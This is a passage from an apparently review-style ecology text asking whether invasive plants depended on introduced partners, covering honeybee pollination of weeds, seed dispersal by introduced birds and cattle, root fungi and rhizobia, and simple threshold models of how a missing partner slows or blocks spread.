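Later counts fit that view. Goulson and Rotheray (2012), in *Population dynamics of the invasive weed Lupinus arboreus in Tasmania*, found that the number of lupins rose by 76% between 1999 and 2010, or about 5% a year, despite control efforts. They found no clear evidence that the arrival of bumblebees had made a difference. But the counts began seven years after the bumblebee reached Tasmania, so they cannot show how fast the lupin was increasing before then.

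### How many weeds depend on honeybees?

Researchers had reason to think that starthistle, lantana and tree lupin might need bees, so these examples cannot show how common such weeds are. In *An assessment of the contribution of honey bees (Apis mellifera)*, Butz Huryn and Moller (1995) looked more broadly at the weeds of New Zealand's protected natural areas. From published records, they judged that honeybees probably visited 43% of the weeds, including half of the problem weeds, but concluded that honeybees "probably do not contribute substantially to weed problems".

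They argue in part that many weeds can reproduce without insects. Some rely on wind for pollination, some fertilize themselves, and others make seed without fertilization or spread mainly by runners and fragments. But only nine of the 33 problem weeds they examined were in these groups. Sixteen needed pollination and were visited by honeybees, and the pollination of the other eight was unknown. One of the sixteen, Darwin's barberry, depended almost entirely on honeybees.

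Those figures do not support the idea that most serious weeds can do without insects. They also do not show that sixteen weeds need honeybees, because flies, native bees or bumblebees may pollinate the same flowers.

Bee visits are an unreliable measure of pollination. *Introduced weeds pollinated by introduced bees* reports that introduced bees favour introduced plants and are the main or only visitors to many of them. But a bee can take nectar without leaving suitable pollen. In *Pollinator Interactions with Yellow Starthistle (Centaurea solstitialis)*, Leong, Kremen and Roderick (2014) recorded more bee visits to starthistle in cities and on farmland than in natural areas in and around the San Francisco Bay Area, yet the city and farmland plants set less seed. One possible reason is that bees in gardens and fields visit many other plants and so deliver more pollen from other species.

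Honeybees can also make most of the visits to a plant that hardly needs them. Researchers in San Diego County removed honeybees from 16 small plots of clustered tarweed, a native annual that benefits from pollen from other plants. Honeybees made 92% of the visits in the comparison plots, but removing them cut seed production by only 14%. The figure may not apply to introduced weeds, but it shows why honeybees' share of visits is a poor measure of how much they contribute to seed production.

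Pollen limitation can also vary within a species. Goulson and Derwent cite Parker's finding that Scotch broom in the United States was very short of pollen at some sites and not at others, depending on how many bees of each species lived nearby. Gorse grows on the Chatham Islands, which have no honeybees or bumblebees, but it sets much less seed there than in mainland New Zealand.

### Why more seed may not mean more plants

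Even where honeybees greatly increase a weed's seed production, the number of plants may stay the same because space is limited. Suppose a patch of ground has room for 100 adult plants and receives 10,000 seeds that could grow there. If the plants lost half their pollination and produced half as many seeds, the patch would still receive 5,000, or 50 for every space. A larger share of the seedlings might also survive, because they would have fewer neighbours.

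Extra seed matters more at the edge of an invasion, where there is plenty of room and few seeds arrive. It also makes it more likely that a seed will travel unusually far and start a new population. Honeybees could therefore help a weed spread faster without making it denser in the places it already fills. A study that measured only established stands would miss this effect.

Goulson and Derwent admit that nobody knew whether seed production limited lantana's population growth, though they thought it common sense that more seed would make the plant more invasive. They also note that several of the more effective insects released to control lantana eat its seeds, which suggests that losing seed can hold the plant back. But control has varied greatly with climate and the strain of lantana, and in many regions the insects have had little effect.

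It is hard to connect seed with population growth even when researchers have counts of both, as they do for tree lupin. Of the populations that existed in 1999, 43% had died out by 2010, but new ones more than replaced them. Some coastal populations had grown fourfold, while inland populations tended to be smaller and more likely to disappear. Large populations had more seed per plant in 2010. Good pollination may have made them large, or large patches of flowers may have attracted more bees. In the second case, the lupin would become harder to control as it spread, because larger patches would be better pollinated.

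Lantana showed the opposite pattern. About 16% of its flowers set fruit in populations of fewer than 20 plants, compared with 11% or 12% in larger ones, perhaps because crowded plants compete for light and water, which they need as well as pollen to make seed.

### Plants that fertilize themselves

A plant that can fertilize itself avoids the problem. In the 1950s and 1960s, the botanist Herbert Baker argued that such plants should be especially good colonists because a single plant can found a population. Razanajatovo and colleagues (2016) tested this idea in a global study of 1,752 species of flowering plant, comparing each species' ability to fertilize itself with whether and where it had naturalized. They found that self-pollination was linked with establishment in new regions.

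Part of the link between self-fertilization and naturalization was indirect. Self-fertilizing species are more likely to live for only a year or two and to have large native ranges, and species with either trait naturalize more often. People may be more likely to pick up and carry widespread plants. When the researchers separated these routes statistically, the ability to self-fertilize was still directly associated with naturalizing in more regions.

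This supports Baker's idea, but the advantage may have little to do with pollinators. A lone plant that cannot use its own pollen will set no seed even in a garden full of bees, because it has no mate. A self-fertilizing plant can reproduce without a mate or pollinators, so the comparison does not show which matters more. The comparison is also about naturalization, not spread, and a plant that easily replaces itself may still not spread far.

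Tocalote, a close relative of yellow starthistle, is also an introduced plant on Santa Cruz Island, but it can fertilize itself. In 1994 Barthell, Thorp and colleagues put the same three kinds of bag on the flower heads of 30 tocalote plants in two places. More than 90% of the seeds were viable whether all bees or none could reach the flowers, and the small differences between treatments were not significant. This makes it less likely that the bags themselves had reduced starthistle's seed.

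Tocalote should be the better invader by Baker's argument, and it seems to be on California's Channel Islands. It grows on all eight islands, while botanists have described conspicuous starthistle populations on only two, Santa Cruz and Santa Catalina, both of which have had honeybees. This fits with starthistle needing honeybees, but people may also have brought more weeds to those two islands along with the bees.

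Across the western United States, starthistle has been the more successful of the two. Barthell and colleagues attribute this to its arrival in a region where honeybees became abundant and to its flowering in summer, when most other plants have slowed their growth and compete less for water. Self-fertilization helps a plant start a population, but a plant with enough bees and less competition can overtake one that fertilizes itself.

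### An island that lost its honeybees

Removing honeybees from a whole landscape would test their importance better than bagging flowers. Adrian Wenner, Robbin Thorp and John Barthell did this on Santa Cruz Island to help the native bees, and they describe the project in *Biological Control and Eradication of Feral Honey Bee Colonies* (2009).

A beekeeper had brought honeybees to the island in the 1880s and abandoned them. By the end of 1993 the team had found more than 200 wild colonies and destroyed 153, but it could not reach many of the rest because of floods and thickets of fennel. That winter the team caught 85 honeybees, put one parasitic *Varroa* mite on each and released them. The mite has killed honeybee colonies across much of the world but does not breed on the island's native bees.

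The number of new swarms hardly changed for two years, then fell steeply in 1996, and the team never caught another swarm. In 1993 observers counted 1,681 honeybees in three starthistle plots in one day. In July 2003 they found three honeybees, all in one plot. The last honeybees anyone saw on the island were feeding on rosemary in 2004.

Thorp and colleagues (2002) had predicted that without honeybees, some introduced plants would set less seed, while most native plants would lose little or nothing. Wenner and colleagues also expected starthistle to decline, but their 2009 paper gives no seed counts from after the bees had gone. They warn that any decline could take years or decades, because seed from earlier years was still in the soil. At least two fly species that feed on starthistle had also reached the island since 1993, so if the plant became scarce, it would be hard to tell how much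 of the decline the flies caused.

Other bees may also have replaced some of the lost pollination. After honeybees declined, the team recorded *Halictus farinosus*, a native sweat bee almost as large as a honeybee, on starthistle for the first time. An introduced leafcutter bee, *Megachile apicalis*, also visits starthistle and had been spreading across the island with it.

Barthell, Thorp and colleagues, in *An Island Ecosystem after Honey Bees*, tested whether starthistle could draw native bees away from gumplant. They cleared the starthistle from a patch of gumplant, then placed thistles next to some of the gumplants and extra gumplants next to others. The gumplants beside thistles received significantly fewer visits from native pollinators. So starthistle could still attract pollinators on an island without honeybees, but visits to gumplant do not show how much seed the thistles set.

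The mainland is less suited to the same test. *Varroa* had made wild honeybees scarce in coastal California by 1999, but they recovered over the next 15 years (Thomson, 2016, *Local bumble bee decline linked to recovery of honey bees*). Beekeepers also keep hives there, so a weed may have honeybees nearby even when the wild colonies have died. A convincing test would compare open-pollinated and hand-pollinated starthistle flowers where honeybees are present and where they are gone, then count the plants for longer than the old seed can survive in the soil.

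## Introduced birds and mammals that carry seeds

A well-pollinated plant can produce thousands of seeds and still not spread if they all fall beneath it. Animals disperse most of the world's worst invasive plants, as Muñoz and Ackerman point out in *Invasive plants and mutualistic interactions between fleshy fruits and frugivorous animals*. In many places those animals were also introduced. People have released songbirds and brought in cattle where introduced plants were already growing, so we can sometimes ask whether the plants could spread only after the animals arrived.

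### What an animal does for a seed

How far an animal carries a seed from the parent plant depends on how long the seed stays in the animal's gut and how far it travels in that time. Thibault and colleagues (2018), in *Liaisons dangereuses*, studied the red-vented bulbul, an Asian songbird introduced to New Caledonia. Median gut passage times were between 15 and 41 minutes, which corresponded to journeys of about 77 to 92 m. Two such journeys, one in each generation, would take a plant past the 100 m mark that botanists use to define an invasion.

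The animal also strips off pulp that can keep a seed from germinating. On the Pacific island of Saipan, 31% of chilli seeds planted inside whole fruits came up, compared with 80% of seeds cleaned by hand and 91% of seeds that had passed through a starling, according to *Seed dispersal as an ecosystem service*. *Similar seed dispersal systems by local frugivorous birds* reports a similar result for American pokeweed outside its native range, where 13% of seeds germinated in intact fruit, 60% after cleaning by hand and 79% after passing through local birds. Most of the benefit therefore came from removing the pulp, and digestion added a little more. Pulp also rots, and insects eat it, so a fallen fruit may eventually release its seeds without a bird.

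Finally, an animal may leave the seed in a good place to grow. Birds drop many seeds while perching in trees, and some plants establish better under trees than in the open.

A plant without an animal to carry its seeds loses these benefits but can often stay naturalized. A tree that lives for a century needs only one surviving seedling to replace itself, and its death opens a gap where a seedling can grow.

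An introduced snake wiped out nearly all the forest birds on Guam. *Effects of an invasive predator cascade to plants via mutualism disruption* compared two native trees there with the same species on nearby islands that still had birds, and estimated that the loss of birds had reduced the number of new seedlings by 61% to 92%. Even a 92% reduction leaves some seedlings, but these trees were already widespread when the birds disappeared. An introduced species starting from a few gardens would have far fewer trees producing seeds.

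### The red-whiskered bulbul on Réunion and Mauritius

The red-whiskered bulbul, another Asian songbird, reached Mauritius in the 1890s and neighbouring Réunion in the 1970s. Mandon-Dalger, Clergeau and colleagues (2004), in *Relationships between alien plants and an alien bird species on Reunion Island*, examined its diet in different seasons and in places where it was common or scarce. The bird ate mostly fruit, and the main introduced plants made up more than 80% of the food items.

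The researchers tested the seeds of four invasive plants: lantana, Brazilian pepper, a bramble and the tropical shrub *Clidemia hirta*. For three of them, more seeds germinated once the pulp was removed. Passing through the bird further raised the germination of Brazilian pepper and made lantana germinate faster. Thibault and colleagues also describe the red-vented bulbul's effect on Brazilian pepper in New Caledonia as positive, but 10% of digested seeds germinated, compared with 7% of undigested seeds, a difference that chance could easily explain.

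The plants seem to help the bulbul in return. Sites on Réunion with plants such as *Clidemia*, which fruits all year, had more bulbuls than sites with Brazilian pepper, which fruits seasonally. More bulbuls could spread more *Clidemia*, which would feed more bulbuls. However, Mandon-Dalger and colleagues did not follow the plants over time, and other differences between the sites may have affected the number of birds.

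A plant's history before the bulbul arrived would be a better test of whether it needed the bird. Sri Lankan privet, a small tree that invades forest on both islands, reached Réunion in the 1960s, according to the conservation organization IUCN. It then had roughly a decade there without the bulbul, which is too short to show that it could not have spread alone, because a newly introduced tree needs years to mature and build up a population. IUCN also mentions that the tree may instead have succeeded because it fruits heavily without its natural enemies.

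The islands also had native animals that could carry seeds. Réunion has a native fruit-eating bulbul, and Mauritius has a native bulbul, a flying fox (a large fruit bat) and a fruit-eating skink. *Novel plant–frugivore network on Mauritius is unlikely to compensate for the extinction* (Heinen, Florens and colleagues, 2023) reconstructs which animals have eaten the fruit of the island's native plants over more than four centuries. Eleven of the island's 26 native fruit-eaters have died out, and 14 introduced ones have become established. The flying fox and the native bulbul now account for 176 of the 196 known pairings in which an animal is likely to disperse a native plant's seeds.

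Heinen and colleagues left introduced plants out of their data, so the data do not show how much privet or *Clidemia* the native animals carry. They do show that a list of fruit-eaters can mislead. The extinctions removed 203 pairings between an animal and a native plant whose fruit it ate, and the introductions added 173. But the red-whiskered bulbul is the only introduced fruit-eater that generally disperses seeds, and the others mostly destroy them. Macaques on Mauritius can ruin every seed they handle because they pick the fruit unripe. Studies elsewhere found that black rats destroy about 65% of seeds and pigs 86%, although pigs of the same species carry live fungal spores to pines on Isla Victoria.

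### Starlings, cattle and white-eyes

*Acacia cyclops*, an Australian shrub, has invaded long stretches of the South African coast. A fatty red stalk surrounds each seed and attracts birds. European starlings, released at the Cape in the late 1890s, eat the stalks and spread the seeds. Several native South African birds do the same, and people had begun planting the shrub to stabilize sand dunes decades before the starlings came, so it already had carriers when they arrived.

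An introduced bird may be a poorer seed carrier than a native one. In *Ingestion by an invasive parakeet species reduces germination success*, Thabethe, Wilson and colleagues (2015) fed captive birds in South Africa the fruit of four invasive plants, including guava and camphor tree. The seeds germinated less well after passing through an introduced parakeet than through native turacos.

Native animals seem to have done much less to spread prickly acacia, *Acacia nilotica*, in Australia, and there is little evidence that native mammals carry much of its seed. The tree comes from Africa and Asia, where large mammals eat its pods. Graziers in Queensland planted it for shade and fodder from the 1890s, largely in sheep country. Cattle eat the pods and pass many seeds intact, often days later and far from the tree, while sheep destroy most of the seeds they eat.

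Prickly acacia was present for decades before it formed dense stands over large areas, and its spread accelerated as graziers replaced sheep with cattle. This timing is consistent with a plant that had lacked a partner, but the rapid spread also followed runs of unusually wet years, which let more seedlings survive. Floods also carry the pods along watercourses. Cattle probably made the invasion much faster and spread the tree to higher ground that floodwater does not reach, but the record does not separate their effect from that of the rain.

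Firetree, *Myrica faya*, is a small tree from the Azores, Madeira and the Canary Islands that fixes nitrogen with the help of *Frankia*. Portuguese settlers brought it to Hawaii in the late nineteenth century. The Japanese white-eye, a small songbird, arrived in 1929. Peter Vitousek and Lawrence Walker studied the tree's invasion of Hawaii Volcanoes National Park in the 1980s and found that native and introduced birds ate its fruit, and that the white-eye was especially important.

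Their seed traps caught between 6 and 60 firetree seeds per square metre each year under the native trees where birds perched, and none in the open. Seeds that the researchers planted also established better under those trees, so the birds were moving seeds to places where they were more likely to grow.

The white-eye's contribution is hard to judge from the dates because foresters were planting firetree in Hawaii in the same decade that people released the bird. Its importance probably depended on which native birds remained. Pejchar (2015), in *Introduced birds incompletely replace seed dispersal by a native frugivore*, compared places with and without Hawaii's last abundant native fruit-eater. Where that bird was missing, seeds fell less often, came from fewer species and were more often small. Firetree has small seeds, so a white-eye can carry them even where the native bird has gone.

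### O'ahu, where nearly all the carriers are introduced

On the Hawaiian island of O'ahu, every native bird that specialized in eating fruit is extinct. To learn which birds carry seeds there now, Vizentin-Bugoni and colleagues (2019; annotated for students in Science in the Classroom's *Hawaiʻi Gets Hit by New Birds on the Block*) collected 3,278 droppings from 21 bird species at seven sites over three years and picked out 109,424 viable seeds.

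Vizentin-Bugoni and colleagues counted a dispersal event whenever a dropping contained viable seeds of a plant. They recorded 1,792 events involving 15 kinds of bird and 44 kinds of plant, of which 13 birds and 29 plants were introduced. Introduced plants made up 93.3% of the events. Native birds accounted for only four events, all involving introduced plants, so introduced birds were responsible for all of the about 120 events involving native plants. The researchers call the introduced birds a "double-edged sword" for conservation because the native plants now have no other birds to carry their seeds.

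Introduced plants may produce most of the fruit in these forests, so the birds do not necessarily prefer introduced fruit. Droppings also exclude seeds that birds carry in their bills and drop, and they do not show how many seeds grew into plants.

Four introduced species carry most of the seeds: the Japanese white-eye, the red-billed leiothrix and the two bulbuls. Fruit makes up only about 10% to 30% of their diets, according to *Ecomorphological relationships and invasion history of non‐native terrestrial bird species on O‘ahu*. Unlike a fig wasp, which cannot persist without its fig, these birds can live on insects and other food, so they can establish on an island before a given plant arrives and carry its seeds once it does.

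Even an animal introduced as a predator can become a seed carrier. People brought the great kiskadee to Bermuda to control an introduced lizard, and it now eats the fruit of orange jessamine, an introduced shrub. *Gardening on oceanic islands* reports that 96% of 26 pellets that kiskadees coughed up in 2022 and 2023 contained jessamine seeds.

The birds and plants on O'ahu also change partners readily. On average, two sites shared only 43% of their bird-plant pairings. Nearly half of the difference came from pairs that lived at both sites but interacted at only one. If a plant loses one bird, another may therefore carry its seeds.

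Vizentin-Bugoni and colleagues explored this by removing birds from a computer model, either at random or starting with those that carried seeds from the most plant species. O'ahu's plants were about as secure as those in 42 other seed-dispersal networks around the world. The model counts a plant as lost once its last carrier is gone, which is a worse outcome than Guam's. But it counts a plant as safe while any carrier remains, even one that rarely eats its fruit, so it may underestimate how much the plant's spread would slow.

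### Carriers without an invasion, and new carriers

Seed carriers alone do not make a plant invasive. The review of mutualisms by Richardson, Allsopp and colleagues describes 19 introduced shrubs with fleshy fruit near Montpellier, in southern France. None had invaded, although the area has plenty of birds that eat such fruit. Something else must have held the shrubs back, perhaps the dry summers or competition from native shrubs.

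The Montpellier record is valuable because it includes the failures that studies of invasive plants usually leave out. But birds were present throughout, so it does not show that the shrubs could have spread without them.

Plants can also gain seed carriers that neither they nor their relatives have met before. In Australia, black cockatoos have learned to eat pine seeds. These birds evolved with the woody fruits of trees such as banksias, and their bills are strong enough to tear open a pine cone. They sometimes carry a cone away and drop it with seeds still inside, but they are not very efficient carriers because they eat most of the seeds they remove. Pine seeds also travel on the wind, so the pines did not need cockatoos to start spreading.

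### Did any plant have to wait for its carrier?

None of these cases meets all four tests for a precondition. *Acacia cyclops* had native carriers in South Africa from the start, and firetree had them in Hawaii. Native fruit-eaters also lived on Réunion and Mauritius, although it is less clear how much fruit they took from the introduced plants. The germination experiments show that birds improve a seed's chances of germinating. But nobody added a carrier to one population of a stalled plant, withheld it from another and compared how far the two spread.

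Prickly acacia comes closest to being a plant that became invasive only after its partner arrived, because it had few native carriers and spread rapidly after cattle became common. But floods could also move its pods, and the wet years are a serious rival explanation. On O'ahu, introduced birds as a group may now be necessary for some shrubs to keep spreading through the forests, but no single bird species seems to be, and the study did not include a forest without introduced birds. Introduced carriers generally seem to speed up invasions and extend them to places that the plants would otherwise have reached late or not at all.

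Plants with very large seeds are the most likely exceptions. O'ahu has no large fruit-eating birds left, and nothing disperses its large native fruits. On Mauritius, the red-whiskered bulbul does not seem to eat the largest fruits. An introduced tree with very large seeds could stay close to where people planted it, even on an island with many bulbuls and white-eyes, unless a larger animal, water or people carried its seeds.

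## When a missing partner blocks spread, and how often it does

An introduced plant often finds its partner in some places and not in others. On Isla Victoria, for example, the pines' fungi were scarce in soil far from the plantations, but some seedlings there still picked one up. Whether such a shortage stops a plant's spread or only slows it depends on how scarce the partner is, how badly the plant does without it, and how many offspring the plant can leave with it. The following calculation uses made-up numbers to show how these three factors combine.

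### A threshold for spread

Where the partner lives everywhere, each plant leaves over its life an average of R0 offspring that survive and reproduce. If the partner lives at only a share p of the sites where seeds land, and every seed that lands elsewhere fails, that average falls to R0 × p. The population grows only if R0 × p is above 1, so p has to exceed 1/R0.

With R0 = 5, the threshold is 20% of sites. If the partner lives at 30% of sites, each plant leaves 1.5 successful offspring and the population spreads. If the partner lives at only 10%, each plant leaves 0.5, and the population dies out unless people keep planting. A plant with R0 = 50 would need the partner at only 2% of sites. So the same soil can have enough of a fungus for one tree but too little for another, even if both depend on it completely.

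R0 also depends on seed-eating animals, climate and other conditions. If animals eat so many seeds that R0 falls from 5 to 1.5, the share of sites that must have the partner for the plant to spread rises from 20% to 67%. Seed-eaters and missing fungi each make the other harder for pines to overcome, so they are not simply rival explanations for the scarcity of pines on Isla Victoria. If R0 is below 1, perhaps because the climate is unsuitable, the plant fails even with its partner at every site.

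The calculation assumes that the sites with the partner are scattered evenly, but real partners tend to be clumped. If a fungus fills the soil within 200 m of a plantation and is absent beyond, the tree can fill that area and then stop spreading, however common the fungus is across the region on average. Spread therefore depends on the partner's share of the sites that seeds reach.

### Plants that can partly do without

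Most plants don't fail completely without their partner. Let e be a plant's success without the partner, as a fraction of its normal success. The average number of successful offspring is then

R0 × (p + (1 − p)e).

Where the partner is completely absent, a plant leaves R0 × e successful offspring, where e is the share of its normal success that it achieves alone. If that number is above 1, the plant spreads anyway, and the partner only speeds it up. If it is below 1, the plant cannot spread until the partner occupies enough sites. With R0 = 5, the plant needs its partner to spread if e is below 20%. A plant with e = 10% needs the partner at about 11% of sites, compared with 20% for a plant that has no success alone.

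A plant with e = 30% leaves 1.5 successful offspring without any partner, so it spreads, but slowly. Its population takes 17 generations to grow a thousandfold, compared with between four and five if the partner is everywhere. For a tree with a 20-year generation, that is about 340 years instead of 86. After a century without its partner, the tree would have increased less than eightfold, and a botanist might reasonably conclude that the species does not invade.

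Losing a partner can reduce a plant's speed of spread by less than it reduces the number of offspring. In the simplest model of spread, seeds scatter around the parent in a bell-shaped pattern, and the front of the population advances by σ√(2 ln R) in each generation, where σ is the standard deviation of the distance seeds travel along the line of advance and R is the number of successful offspring per plant. If losing the partner cuts R by 70%, from 5 to 1.5, the front's speed only halves, from 1.8σ to 0.9σ per generation. The speed drops more steeply as R approaches 1, where the front stops. In real plants, a few seeds travel unusually far, which makes the front move faster both with and without the partner.

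To apply this to a real plant, researchers would need to measure both R0 and e over the plant's whole life. The experiments on pines, acacias and starthistle each measured one stage, such as seedling growth or seed set. If a seedling reaches half its normal height without rhizobia, e could be 50%, or close to zero if short seedlings die in their first drought.

### Two partners that a plant needs, and two that can stand in for each other

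Suppose a plant with R0 = 5 needs two partners at the same site, and each partner lives at 40% of sites. If the partners occur independently, both are present at 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of sites. The plant then leaves 5 × 0.16 = 0.8 successful offspring on average, so it does not spread. If it needed only one of the partners, it would leave 5 × 0.4 = 2, which is enough to spread.

If the two partners can replace each other, the plant fails only at the 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of sites where both are missing. It succeeds at the other 64%, leaves 5 × 0.64 = 3.2 successful offspring and spreads readily. For the plant to spread, each partner must occupy about 45% of sites if both are necessary, but only about 11% if either will do.

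Figs come close to the first case, because a fig needs a wasp to set seed and an animal to carry the seed away. The wasp and the animal act at different stages, but a shortage of either still multiplies the effect of a shortage of the other. Pines with several suitable fungi, and shrubs whose fruit many birds eat, are closer to the second case.

The result also depends on whether the partners live in the same places. If both occur at the same 40% of sites, the plant leaves 2 successful offspring whether it needs both or only one. If each occurs at 40% of sites but they never share a site, a plant that needs both leaves no successful offspring, while a plant that can use either leaves 4. Root partners may often arrive together, because soil from a plantation can bring many microbes at once. A list of the partners present in a country does not show whether they occur at the same sites.

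### How a long delay can end in rapid spread

So far p has been fixed, but a plant can raise it by feeding its partner. Pine roots feed fungi, which release spores, and old legume nodules release bacteria into the soil. Each new plant can therefore make nearby sites more suitable for the next.

Suppose that foresters maintain a plantation of a tree that depends completely on its partner and has R0 = 5. In each generation, ten young trees grow at the plantation's edge, where the partner is always present. The partner is at first absent from the surrounding land. The share of sites there with the partner then rises by four percentage points per generation through spread from the plantation, and by one more point for every ten escaped trees. Each escaped tree lives for one generation.

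| Generation | Share of sites with the partner | Successful offspring per escaped tree | Escaped trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 10% | 0.5 | 13 |
| 4 | 21% | 1.0 | 22 |
| 6 | 34% | 1.7 | 55 |
| 8 | 58% | 2.9 | 241 |
| 10 | 100% | 5.0 | about 3,100 |

The partner passes the 20% threshold in the fourth generation, but the soil does not change suddenly. There are only 22 escaped trees at that point, which most people would not notice, and the invasion becomes obvious several generations later. The partner's arrival, the crossing of the threshold and the first report of an invasion can therefore have quite different dates, and historical records usually include only the last.

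If the escaped trees did not feed the partner, the partner would gain only the four points per generation from the plantation, and there would be about 270 escaped trees by the tenth generation. So a delay can occur without feedback, but feedback makes the later increase much steeper.

Without the plantation in this example, the first ten trees would leave no successful offspring, and a partner that lives only with those trees would disappear too. The plant has to persist until the partner is common enough, which it can do through repeated planting, as with pines, or a long life. If a partner has a 2% chance of reaching a site each year, a plant that lives for three years has a 6% chance of still being there when it arrives, while one that lives for 50 years has a 64% chance. The Moreton Bay figs in New Zealand could survive until their wasps arrived because an adult fig does not need a wasp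 to stay alive.

Some field evidence supports the feedback. *Advancing the science of microbial symbiosis to support invasive species management* cites a study in Jamaica by Zimpfer and colleagues, who found that *Frankia* able to colonize roots became scarcer with distance from established casuarinas. The trees had probably increased the amount of *Frankia* in the soil around them, though trees would also establish more easily where the bacterium was already common.

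The partner can reach new ground before the plant does. Rhizobia can travel long distances in dust storms, according to *How might bacteriophages shape biological invasions?*, and *Rhizopogon* spores can lie in soil for years before a pine seed lands there. A plant at the invasion front then has nearly its full R0, despite depending on the partner. But if the two have to advance together, the partner is scarcest at the front, so a dependent plant spreads most slowly there.

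### What published models add

In a 2001 paper, Matthew Parker modeled how legumes and their bacteria colonize new habitats together, and concluded that a shortage of suitable bacteria may often stop the legumes from colonizing. The simple threshold gives the same result for a legume that does badly without rhizobia. Neither model can be used to establish how often this happens, because that depends on how many habitats lack the bacteria and how poor their soils are. Agronomists have reported many crops that formed no nodules when they first reached a new region, and Simonsen and colleagues found that nodulating legumes have reached fewer new regions than other legumes. Both findings are consistent with Parker's conclusion, but neither is a count of failed colonizations in the wild.

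The threshold seems to be common to many models of mutualism. *Ecological theory of mutualism* reviews 90 years of models of two partner species and finds that, across many kinds of benefit and levels of detail, the species tend to coexist stably when they are common but can decline below some density. This pattern appears when the benefit of having more partners levels off, as it must once a plant has all the pollen or phosphorus it can use.

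The review distinguishes thresholds that arise because partners are too rare from those that arise because the plant itself is too rare, which ecologists call an Allee effect. Adding fungi helps when partners are too rare, but a few scattered plants may be too far apart to exchange pollen however many bees there are. Some models also have an upper threshold, because partners consume the plant's sugar or nectar, and too many of them can take more than they provide.

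*Towards a theory of microbially-mediated invasion encompassing parasitism and mutualism* (2025) presents a newer model that adds native plants. It tracks native and introduced hosts together with the microbes they share. In the terms used above, native plants that support a suitable fungus raise p before the introduced plant arrives. The model also covers harmful microbes, so sharing does not always help the newcomer. It is closer to a real forest than a model of a plant and one partner on empty ground, but using it to predict a particular invasion would require measuring many more quantities.

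### Other causes of a late start

A plant that spreads little for decades and then rapidly may never have lacked a partner, because steady growth can also look like a delay. Ten trees that multiply by 1.8 in every generation become only 105 after four generations but about 3,600 after ten, close to the final number in the table. Their growth rate stays the same throughout, whereas trees that at first lack a partner multiply faster as it becomes common. Researchers can detect this difference from several counts spread over the whole period, but not from two counts near the end.

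A small number of founders is another common cause. Zenni and colleagues explain that a small population has little genetic variety, may inbreed, and can lose useful traits by chance. Later introductions from other parts of the native range can restore some variety and help the plant cope with more kinds of site. Growers usually import ornamental trees in smaller numbers than forestry trees, so ornamentals may start more slowly for this reason alone.

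Trees also take a long time to mature. If a tree first produces seed at age 15, it cannot have grandchildren for 30 years, so it cannot count as invasive before then. A species that foresters test in one garden and later plant by the million will seem to start spreading when the large-scale planting begins. A run of wet years can also let many seedlings survive at once, as happened with prickly acacia in Queensland.

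Finally, the plant may have been spreading long before anyone recorded it. Botanists may overlook a few seedlings, then record the species wherever they see it once it becomes a known weed.

These causes leave different evidence:

- If recording is the problem, tree rings should reveal escaped trees much older than the first report.
- If the plant was only slow to mature, its early seedlings should have been healthy, and the delay should match the age at which it first seeds.
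- If planting explains the increase, the number of escaped trees per planted tree should stay about the same.
- If the weather explains it, the plant should increase in the same years at sites with and without the partner.
- If new genetic variety explains it, the plants that spread should descend at least partly from the later introductions.

If a missing partner was blocking spread, the timing should differ from place to place, with the plant spreading first where the partner arrived first. Before the partner arrives, seedlings should be stunted or flowers should set little seed. Planting can also confuse this test, because foresters often brought fungi to the places where they planted the most trees.

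An experiment can separate the causes better than dates can. Researchers could add seed to some plots beyond the invasion's edge, the partner to others, both to a third group and neither to a fourth. If added seed alone produces plants that reproduce, the plant was short of seed at that site. If seed produces such plants only where the partner was also added, the plant needed the partner there. The experiment would have to run until the new plants had offspring, which is probably why such experiments are rare.

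Galloway, Price and colleagues, in *Rare legumes are missing mutualists*, carried out part of such a test with three legumes that people are trying to restore to places where they have become rare. They inoculated the seedlings with three strains of rhizobia suited to each species and grew them in a greenhouse and in the field. The plants did lack suitable bacteria, but plant-eating animals and site conditions mattered more for whether the reintroductions succeeded. Because these plants are native, the result is not direct evidence of how often introduced plants lack partners, but it does show that a partner can be missing without being the main obstacle.

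Alon, Waitz and colleagues studied *Calicotome villosa*, a common legume shrub, across its native range. In one large area they found neither the shrub nor its usual partner, *Bradyrhizobium*, and seedlings grown in pots of soil from that area formed no nodules. The shrub may be absent because the bacteria are missing. But soil type strongly affected where the shrub grew, so the soil itself might keep the shrub out, and the bacteria might be absent because they have no host. Adding *Bradyrhizobium* to field plots there would help show which explanation is right.

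### How many plants could face this limit?

Plant groups vary greatly in their need for root fungi. *Should I stay or should I go* (Correia and colleagues, 2018) gives these approximate shares of plant species: 80% partner with arbuscular fungi, 9% are orchids with their own kinds of fungi, 2% have ectomycorrhizal fungi, 1% belong to the heather family and have another type, and 8% have none.

Plants in the small groups, such as ectomycorrhizal plants and orchids, are the most likely to be blocked. Most ectomycorrhizal plants cannot complete their life cycle without their fungi, according to *Early successional ectomycorrhizal fungi are more likely to naturalize* (Vlk, Tedersoo and colleagues, 2020). Many orchids cannot even become seedlings without fungi, because their tiny seeds hold too little food. By contrast, most plants with arbuscular fungi can grow and reproduce without them. *Mycorrhizal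 Symbioses and Plant Invasions* (Pringle, Bever and colleagues, 2009) reports that adding a fungus often increases the weight of these plants by 5% to 20%, though the effect can be much larger or negative.

Pringle and colleagues expected invasive plants to be mostly species that need no fungus or can do without one. They tried to check this against a list of 82 plants that do serious ecological damage in the United States, but information on root fungi existed for only 33 of them. Fifteen of the 33 (45%) had arbuscular fungi, and the other 18 had none, could do without them or had more than one kind. Among 74 introduced plants with insignificant effects, information existed for 13, of which seven (54%) had arbuscular fungi. Reclassifying one of those seven would almost erase the difference between the two groups.

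Larger lists gave contradictory results. In California, the 1,019 naturalized species were more likely than the 4,685 natives to belong to families that usually lack root fungi. In Britain, the 121 naturalized species were less likely than the 1,479 natives to belong to such families. Both differences were statistically significant, but plant families differ in many other ways. The cabbage family, for instance, has no root fungi and also includes many crops and farm weeds, which people carry around the world more often than most plants.

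### Global comparisons by type of root fungus

Islands are a good place to look for this limit because a plant and its fungus must both cross the sea. In *Mycorrhizal fungi influence global plant biogeography*, Delavaux, Weigelt and colleagues (2019) used about 1.4 million records of some 200,000 plant species in about 1,100 regions. A smaller share of native plants had root fungi on islands than on mainlands, and the share was smaller still on more isolated islands. We would expect this pattern if many plants that needed fungi reached remote islands but failed to establish.

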